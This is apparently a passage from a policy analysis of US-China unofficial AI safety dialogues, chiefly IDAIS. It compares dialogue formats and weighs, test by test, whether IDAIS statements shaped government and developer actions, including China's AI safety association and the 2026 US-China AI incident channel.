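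Some closed dialogues publish their participants' names or a summary of their outcomes. In October 2025, American and Chinese former officials and other experts spent four days in Beijing discussing the digital economy off the record. The resulting document, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), lists the members of both delegations. The series was in its eighth round, so its organisers evidently don't think that naming delegates deters people from taking part. IDAIS could probably do the same. CISS also held four dialogues with European experts in 2024 and 2025, in partnership with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation. They published a summary of the outcomes, CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

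### A hundred experts and a long document

Other experts have written together in much larger groups. The Singapore Consensus of 2025 sets out research priorities that more than 100 experts from 11 countries shared. Singapore's government hosted the conference that produced it, and officials from its Infocomm Media Development Authority describe the text in *Strengthening global AI Safety*. It covers three areas:

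- Risk assessment means measuring how likely and how severe a harm is, with methods that outside auditors could also use.
- Development means specifying how a system should behave, building it that way and verifying the result.
- Control means monitoring systems and intervening when necessary, and helping society adapt to them.

A planning committee sent the participants a draft and revised it after their comments, keeping to points of broad agreement. Choosing research as the subject also prevented many arguments, since people who disagree about laws can still want the same research. The officials call the text a living document and have invited comments from governments, companies and civil society. IDAIS does not appear to have asked outsiders to comment on any of its drafts.

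The International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out in February 2026, has a more formal review process. Governments nominate the members of its advisory panel, who comment on drafts along with outside reviewers, but Bengio and the writers decide what to include.

The report makes no policy recommendations, so its contributors don't have to agree on what anyone should do. When they disagree about the evidence, they can say so in the text. If one study finds that a chatbot helps novices grow a virus and another finds that it doesn't, they can describe both and explain how the methods differed. A sceptic like Sayash Kapoor could therefore contribute without endorsing a warning.

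In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent foreign-policy think tank, cited the report as evidence that AI was advancing rapidly, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. A later essay from CISS suggested organising official US-China talks around the report's three categories of risk: misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. The report was meant to assess evidence, but it has also influenced proposals for an agenda, although its categories are broad enough to suit almost any meeting about AI.

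The report's weakness is that AI progress can outpace it. The think tank's example of rapid progress was Anthropic's Mythos model, which came out two months after the report. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI is also a new rival to Bengio's team. According to Brookings, the panel's first report informed a meeting of all 193 member states in the summer of 2026.

### Four speakers on Capitol Hill

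On 30 April 2026, eleven days after the London meeting closed, Senator Bernie Sanders chaired a public discussion in Washington about existential risks from AI. The speakers were Xue Lan and Zeng Yi from Beijing, Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. At least three of them (Xue, Zeng and Tegmark) had signed IDAIS statements.

Xue's own institute at Tsinghua, I-AIIG, described the event in *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026). The four agreed that AI systems could plausibly become uncontrollable, that current assessments might underestimate this risk and that governments were not doing enough. The institute called this a joint warning but did not mention a signed text.

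Asilomar left doubt about whether Chinese and American scientists could be frank in front of outsiders, and this event partly resolves it. They can evidently discuss loss of control in public, and Xue's institute was happy to publicise his part in the event. But Beijing already tolerated that subject, and the speakers did not have to negotiate anything. Xue also praised China's approach to regulation as adaptive and cooperative. He may well believe this, but a Tsinghua dean would have found it hard to say otherwise on a stage in Washington.

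His most interesting proposal was for "safe zones" in which American and Chinese researchers could work together on safety technology, common standards and risk monitoring. A public panel is a good place to announce such an idea, but a closed group could have spent an afternoon working out the details, such as which laboratories would take part and what they could safely share.

As a famous senator, Sanders attracts attention that four professors could not, but people who dislike his politics may dismiss the warning.

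### Which design suits which aim

| Design | Who chooses participants | What stays private | What comes out | What it can claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS | Conveners and organisers | Discussions, drafts, full attendance | A signed statement | These people share a view |
| Brookings-Tsinghua | The two institutions | Discussions and memos | A glossary and public commentary | Security experts from both countries have tested an idea |
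| Geneva and Thailand | Private organisers | Nearly everything | Press reports | The two sides have talked |
| Singapore Consensus | The government hosts and their planning committee | Conference discussions | Research priorities | Many experts want the same research |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair's team, and governments for the panel | Working drafts | A long assessment | This is what the evidence supports |
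| Sanders event | A senator | Nothing said on stage | The discussion itself | These speakers will say this in public |

A long series like the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue looks best for building trust. It continued through changes of US president, and its participants could spend years on memos and games before they had to publish anything. IDAIS also brings participants back, but they have to finish a joint statement within days.

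Trust among participants may not spread far beyond them, though. Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six people involved in track two or AI safety work to rate 12 possible topics for government talks. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. A sample of 13 people found through one diplomat's contacts and referrals is weak evidence, but the gap is what one would expect if experts come to trust each other faster than their governments do.

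IDAIS is better at setting a political agenda, because a minister who would never read a glossary may read a two-page statement signed by Hinton and Yao. The Singapore Consensus seems better suited to setting a research agenda, because company staff and many others who would do the research helped to shape it.

The International AI Safety Report is the best of these for assessing evidence. It has more reviewers than IDAIS, involves people who doubt the most serious warnings, and can leave a question open. A government that wants to know whether AI can help someone make a weapon should start with the report, then turn to an IDAIS statement for ideas about what to do next.

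Public events are the only format here meant to reach ordinary people directly, though one discussion in Washington won't reach many of them unless journalists cover it. Having an audience also doesn't give the public a say in the conclusions.

Some experts already take part in more than one of these formats. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, for example, contributed to the International AI Safety Report and convenes track two dialogues between American and Chinese experts, so he can carry arguments from one to the other without an official channel. But according to the CISS essay, experts at IDAIS and in track two dialogues have already discussed many of the technical questions about misuse, and the main obstacle is now political. If that is right, governments have more to gain from acting on what these experts have already worked out than from another meeting in any format.

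## Have the statements changed what governments and developers do?

Governments have done some of what IDAIS signatories asked for. China has set up a counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes, and the United States and China have agreed on a channel for AI incidents. But governments also react to dangers they notice themselves, and none appears to have named an IDAIS statement as a reason for a decision. The best evidence of influence is some wording in a Chinese document from 2025, which came from institutes that signatories lead.

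Output legitimacy depends on this influence, because a statement can't make AI safer unless somebody acts on it.

### Four tests

A claim that a statement influenced a decision can be put to four tests:

1. **Timing.** The people who made the decision could have known about the statement before they settled on it.
2. **Documented reference.** Someone involved cited the statement, or their text repeats wording that is unlikely to have come from elsewhere.
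3. **People in common.** A signatory took part in the decision or advised those who did.
4. **Other causes.** The decision is hard to explain without the statement.

Khrushchev's letter about the black boxes easily passed the first two tests, because he wrote it three weeks after the scientists met and named two of them in it.

The tests don't carry equal weight. Timing can only rule a claim out. People in common are easily given too much weight, since Andrew Yao would probably be advising Chinese officials about AI even if IDAIS had never existed. A documented reference is the strongest evidence, but its absence means less in China, where Party decisions don't cite sources. Most of the claims below depend on the fourth test.

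### Enthusiasm, and a UN footnote

The organisers' own claims are the hardest to check. Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines in March 2024, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, but enthusiasm isn't a decision that can be checked. The organisers' summary of the 2025 Shanghai meeting mentions a similar presentation to senior officials and company executives but doesn't report their reaction.

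Ya-Qin Zhang went further after the Venice meeting, saying in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as "a critical and credible source of references" when writing policies and regulations. Zhang is well connected in Beijing and may know this first-hand. But he is one of the four conveners, and FAR.AI published his remark while it housed the Safe AI Forum. He also did not name a regulation, ministry or official that would let outsiders check the claim.

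In its 2025 report, the UN agency ITU wrote that the Oxford and Beijing statements had "informed subsequent official (Track 1) negotiations". The report cites a paper by Siddiqui and colleagues. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS, and signed the Venice statement, so the claim isn't independent of the organisers. The published version of the paper, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, lists IDAIS alongside the official talks and says that unofficial diplomacy "further advanced these cooperative efforts", but it identifies neither a negotiator who used a statement nor a clause that came from one.

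Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents to find subjects on which the two countries might agree, and deliberately left out international declarations. ITU relied on their paper as evidence of influence, which the study was not designed to show.

### Two days before Bletchley

FAR.AI's announcement of the Oxford statement, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety*, is dated 30 October 2023. The British government's summit at Bletchley Park opened on 1 November, and the governments there signed a similar declaration. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes both texts. The scientists warned of misuse and loss of control, and the governments warned of deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

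Diplomats from 28 countries probably did not rewrite a declaration in two days. The Oxford meeting had ended on 20 October, so a participant could have told British officials about it earlier. One signatory, Sana Khareghani, had run the UK Government Office for Artificial Intelligence. But by then Britain had already chosen the risks of frontier AI as the summit's main subject.

The declaration left out the scientists' more unusual demands and, as Sheehan points out, placed no new requirements on the countries that signed it. He also says Chinese officials were worried about being excluded from international rule-making, which gave China a reason to sign that had nothing to do with the scientists. Xi Jinping had called for AI to remain under human control a few weeks before the summit, before the Oxford statement was public. Governments probably influenced the scientists more than the reverse,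 since the organisers released their statement just in time for the summit.

### The Party's call for oversight

In July 2024 the Chinese Communist Party's leadership called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". This is the most likely candidate for the Chinese policy Zhang had in mind two months later.

The timing is consistent with the statement having had some influence. Four months earlier, the Beijing signatories had asked for national regulators and registration of large models, and had presented their statement to senior officials. Yao and Xue Lan, who took part in the dialogues, are also influential in Chinese policy circles.

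According to Sheehan, the Party's official explainer mentioned employment, privacy and the norms of international relations, but none of the dangers in the five red lines. A later article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, came closer by calling for research on "frontier safety technology". Singer and colleagues identify its author as a senior official in Jiangsu Province, so it shows how one provincial official read the policy, which may not be what the leadership meant.

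China had also been regulating AI for three years, with rules for recommendation algorithms in 2021, deepfakes in 2022 and generative AI in 2023. Some of these rules already required safety or security evaluations. The government therefore didn't need foreign scientists to suggest an oversight system. The Beijing statement may have helped officials who wanted the system to cover extreme risks, but there is no public evidence that it did.

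At a Shanghai conference in 2026, Xi called for "early warning and emergency response systems" for AI, according to MIRI. The signatories of the Venice statement had proposed early-warning thresholds and emergency preparedness agreements, but the resemblance is weak evidence that anyone borrowed from IDAIS. Chinese officials use such terms for disasters in general, and the Party's July 2024 document had used "early warning" for biological hazards two months before the Venice meeting.

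The phrase "global public good" is a slightly better sign of possible influence. The Oxford signatories used it in October 2023. The following July, Shanghai AI Laboratory and several Chinese policy advisers published a report called "AI Safety as Global Public Goods". Xue, who had already signed the Beijing statement, was its lead drafter. But economists have applied the term to things like vaccines and a stable climate for decades, so Xue could have chosen it independently of the dialogues.

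### The association and its launch text

The China AI Safety and Development Association is the most promising case. Yao, Xue, Fu Ying and Zeng Yi, whom Singer and colleagues single out as having helped to build it, have all signed IDAIS statements.

The campaign for a Chinese AI safety institute was public by June 2024, when Max Tegmark raised the subject on a panel at the Beijing Academy of AI's annual conference and several Chinese panellists were enthusiastic. In July, Yao and Zhang argued for one at another conference, according to ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* In their IDAIS statement that September, the Venice signatories urged states to encourage such institutes, supporting a campaign that some of them had already begun. The association launched in Paris the following February.

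The association's launch text contains the clearest echo of an IDAIS statement. Xue's institute at Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean, hosted the launch and shared a document with six proposals, which Singer and colleagues reprint in Chinese and English. In one proposal, the association asked for scientific consensus on "risks and red lines" and for early-warning thresholds for systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. In another, it wanted the international community to know about the most advanced AI systems and, in the Chinese version, to be able to curb the "distribution and operation" of dangerous models.

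Eleven months earlier, the Beijing signatories had asked for almost the same two things in the same order. They wanted governments to know about the most advanced AI within their borders and to be able to restrict the distribution and operation of dangerous models. The phrase "early warning" alone would be weak evidence of a link, but this pairing is much more distinctive. Whoever drafted the launch text was probably working from the Beijing statement or knew it well.

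The statement's wording reached an organisation with government backing, but this doesn't show that officials adopted its ideas. The launch text came from institutes that signatories run, so the signatories may have been repeating their own ideas.

Even without the statements, China had a reason to create the association, since it wanted to be represented alongside other countries' institutes, as DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) also noted. Ten jurisdictions had institutes by the Paris summit. When Fu spoke in Paris about Chinese interest in AI risks, she said that the International AI Safety Report had received much attention in China (Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance*). Bengio leads that report too, but it is separate from the dialogues.

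A comparison with France and India suggests what the signatories may have contributed. Both countries announced their own institutes a month before the Paris launch, and according to Singer and colleagues, neither discussed whether advanced AI might be hard to control. China's association did cover catastrophic risks. The desire for a seat explains why China wanted an institute but not why it included those risks, which the beliefs of Yao, Xue and Zeng explain rather well. However, they held those beliefs before IDAIS existed, so the comparison is better evidence for the influence of well-placed scientists than for the influence of their joint statements.

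The association's effect on safety looks small so far. *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, published in Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes it as a loose network without a secretariat. In mid-2025 Singer and colleagues found no dedicated staff or budget for it, whereas Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff.

### What developers signed, and what they did

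Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu AI, signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024. Two months later, Zhipu became the first Chinese company to join the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, under which developers promise to set thresholds for dangerous risks and explain how they will respond. The Beijing meeting may have made Zhang more comfortable with such commitments.

Other companies fit the pattern less well. Kai-Fu Lee heard the red lines proposal in Beijing, and his company 01.AI joined the Seoul commitments in early 2025. MiniMax joined at the same time, although it has never had an IDAIS signatory. ByteDance's head of research signed the Beijing statement, but ByteDance is not among the three Chinese companies that Singer and colleagues list as having joined. Many leading Western developers had joined in Seoul, which gave Chinese companies with international ambitions a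 commercial reason to join.

In 2025, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance among the other signatories was patchy.

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, made a separate set of safety commitments through an industry alliance guided by a government ministry. Hu Naying, who works for the alliance and for a research academy under the same ministry, is among the signatories on IDAIS's website. But Hu is not on any list before Shanghai, and by then the companies had already made their commitments. If anything, the commitments may explain why the organisers invited Hu. The companies, without DeepSeek, renewed the commitments under the association's name in July 2025, with slightly more about frontier risks.

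Shanghai AI Laboratory's Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, written with Concordia AI, is the most plausible case of a developer using the signatories' ideas. It combines red lines with early-warning indicators, as the Beijing and Venice statements together do. Two of the laboratory's researchers, Lu Chaochao and Yang Chao, signed the Venice statement ten months before the framework came out. The Shanghai statement can't have influenced the framework much, because the signatories agreed on it in the month the framework was released.

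The laboratory may have taken the term "red lines" from the dialogues but most of its method from elsewhere. Western developers were already publishing frameworks with capability thresholds, and every company that joined the Seoul commitments was asked to do the same. AI Frontiers describes the laboratory's evaluations as building on global best practices. Still, the laboratory did test models against its framework, which is more than most signatures have led to.

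Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai also used the red line on replication as their test, examining whether existing AI models could copy themselves without human help. They put the idea to real use, since the scientists who drew the line had left others to work out how to measure it. But researchers were interested in self-copying AI before IDAIS. OpenAI had let outside testers look for a similar ability in GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, a year before the Beijing meeting. The signatories made a known danger easier to describe as a limit that countries might share.

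### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

In September 2025, more than 200 people, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, called for an international agreement on things that AI must never do. The Verge's *A 'global call for AI red lines' sounds the alarm* gives two examples, AI that copies itself and AI that impersonates people. Only the first is on the Beijing list.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines came two months after the Shanghai signatories had asked for global red lines. Hinton signed both texts, and other IDAIS signatories were among the first to sign the Global Call. Given this overlap, the earlier statements very likely played some part. The petition's organisers could still have found the phrase elsewhere, since diplomats talked about red lines long before AI became a concern.

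Influencing a petition is not the same as influencing a government, and it may make IDAIS look more effective than it is, because some of the people behind its statements also appear to have backed the petition. The petitioners wanted binding red lines by 2026, but with less than a month of the year left, the United States and China have not announced any.

### Geneva, Mythos and the incident channel

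American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, two months after the Beijing meeting. A meeting between Biden and Xi in San Francisco the previous November had led to the talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the talks produced no joint statement, project or rules. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about restrictions on chips.

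The delegations were badly matched. Foreign ministry officials responsible for North America led the Chinese side, while the American side included specialists in AI safety. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that both countries pair senior officials with technical experts next time. IDAIS could have suggested delegates to each side, but nobody seems to have reported that it did.

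The talks then stopped for two years. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes Sullivan, who urged the incoming Trump team to continue them but found that it wasn't particularly interested. During the gap, IDAIS published its Venice and Shanghai statements, signed by some of the most famous people in computing, but the talks did not resume.

The talks resumed after Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, in April 2026. Officials told the newspaper that alarm about the model in Washington and Beijing had prompted quiet discussions before Trump's visit to China in May. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also mentioned Mythos when he explained the planned talks on television. This comes close to a natural experiment, because the talks restarted within weeks of the model's release after two years of warnings from scientists had failed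 to restart them.

The warnings may still have helped officials understand more quickly what Mythos meant, since a minister who has already heard scientists describe a danger needs less persuading when it arrives. But many other people had also warned about AI and cyberattacks, and their warnings would have had the same effect.

After the May summit, Beijing announced that the two presidents had agreed on talks between their governments. Washington issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Trump told Fox News that it was hard to agree on guardrails with a competing country. Bessent thought the talks might start within four to eight weeks. In late September, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported exchanges about AI during trade negotiations.

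Xi then visited Washington, and the two countries agreed on a regular AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Another round of the dialogue is due in November (Xinhua's *Urgent*, 2026). The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026).

The incident channel is the official measure that looks most like an IDAIS demand. This line between two capitals is a modest version of the incident reporting that the Venice signatories wanted. But governments often set up hotlines for dangerous technologies, and Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported that the two sides also agreed at the same summit to speed up work on crisis communications between their militaries. Officials already discussing a military hotline could easily have thought of one for AI without the IDAIS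 statements.

The channel may also prove useless. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. In 2023, China did not answer when the American defence secretary used an existing military hotline to call about a suspected spy balloon.

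Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but did not describe them. China's account was that AI should stay "always under human control". The Chinese phrase isn't evidence of IDAIS influence, because a science ministry committee used nearly the same words in 2021. Trump's guardrails can't be compared with anyone's proposals without a description of them.

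### Did London reach Washington?

Bessent said in May 2026 that the two countries would draw up a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". The London participants had met a month earlier to discuss the same group and used the same term.

No public document seems to link the two, and the dates are little help in deciding whether they are connected. The London meeting closed on 19 April, and Trump was in China from 13 to 15 May. The earliest dated copy of the statement is the one Tsinghua AIR posted on 27 May. If that was its first publication, Bessent could have known about it only from a participant or an advance copy. Both are possible, since the signatories wanted governments to act quickly.

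A common cause is more likely. The London signatories had AI's new hacking abilities in mind, and Bessent was worried about the sudden improvement in models such as Mythos. Both concerns would tend to lead to the question of how to keep powerful hacking tools from criminals.

Bessent and the London signatories also favored different remedies. Bessent spoke of best practices and was pleased that American companies had cooperated voluntarily, while the signatories wanted a legal basis for testing and delayed release.

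If an unofficial dialogue deserves credit for the agenda, it may not be IDAIS. On 12 May, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, a participant in the Brookings dialogue, mentioned the spread of cyber and biological attack capabilities to non-state actors and proposed a way for the two countries to communicate about AI incidents, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The governments agreed to something similar four months later. Xiao's remarks match what they did at least as closely as the London statement does, though this doesn't prove that Xiao influenced them either.

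### Thirteen opinions on what is possible

Kimmel's poll, published shortly before the September summit, is a rare attempt to find out what former officials think of the topics that experts discuss. Kimmel polled seven former officials who had taken part in US-China dialogues under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six people from track two or AI safety work. They rated each topic from 1 to 5, first for how likely government talks were to make meaningful progress and then for how much it mattered for reducing serious AI risks.

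Both groups valued cooperation, but the former officials considered far less of it feasible. One of the few topics they were hopeful about was using new models to repair flaws in open-source software, which is close to the London proposal to give defenders early access. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, the leading topics were nuclear risk, help with weapons of mass destruction, biosecurity controls on models, and non-state actors. London's agenda therefore seems closer to what governments might accept than the audits and market penalties proposed in Beijing.

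The former officials' caution came from experience. Besides the unanswered hotline, Kimmel cites a 2015 agreement not to steal trade secrets through hacking, which proved unenforceable because neither side trusted the other to judge its intentions.

The poll has serious limits beyond its reliance on Kimmel's contacts and referrals:

- No Chinese officials took part, so the poll covers only American views of what both governments would accept.
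- With seven people in a group, one person who changes a rating from 2 to 4 moves the average by almost 0.3 points.
- Kimmel reports feasibility as a percentage without explaining how a rating from 1 to 5 becomes one.
- Some of the topics came from the paper by Siddiqui and colleagues, so a member of the Safe AI Forum's staff helped to shape the list.

Kimmel also didn't ask whether any statement had changed anyone's mind. Still, if former officials already think the risks matter, they will gain little from another warning by eminent scientists. They would probably learn more from a worked example of how two governments that distrust each other could check each other's claims.

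### If nobody had read the statements

The table gives a rough guess at what would have happened if IDAIS had held the same five meetings but published nothing, and no official had seen a draft. The participants would still know each other, and Mythos would still have come out.

| Event | Without the statements | What might be different |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Much the same text | Nothing visible |
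| The Party's call for oversight | Probably the same | Nothing visible |
| China's AI safety association | Probably a similar body, because China wanted a seat | Less about red lines and dangerous models in its launch text |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework | Probably some framework with thresholds | The term "red lines" |
| Fudan's replication tests | Perhaps similar tests | The standard the researchers used |
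| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Perhaps a similar petition | Its central phrase, and some of its Chinese signatories |
| US-China talks and incident channel | Probably the same, after Mythos | Nothing visible |

Most of the differences are in what scientists wrote and tested rather than in what officials or companies did. One would expect this if the statements had influenced other experts but had little effect on governments.

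The lack of public evidence is also what one would expect if the statements had influenced governments privately. If an official heard Hinton in Beijing and argued for an incident channel behind closed doors two years later, the public record would look the same as if the official had forgotten the presentation. Defenders of IDAIS can therefore reasonably say that the lack of evidence doesn't prove failure, but they can't treat it as evidence of success.

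The more unusual demands are a better guide to the statements' influence, because governments and companies would have been unlikely to think of them independently. No developer appears to have announced that it was spending a third of its research budget on safety, and no country appears to have closed its market to AI from states that failed an international audit. If either had happened, it would have been fairly obvious that the idea came from the statements.
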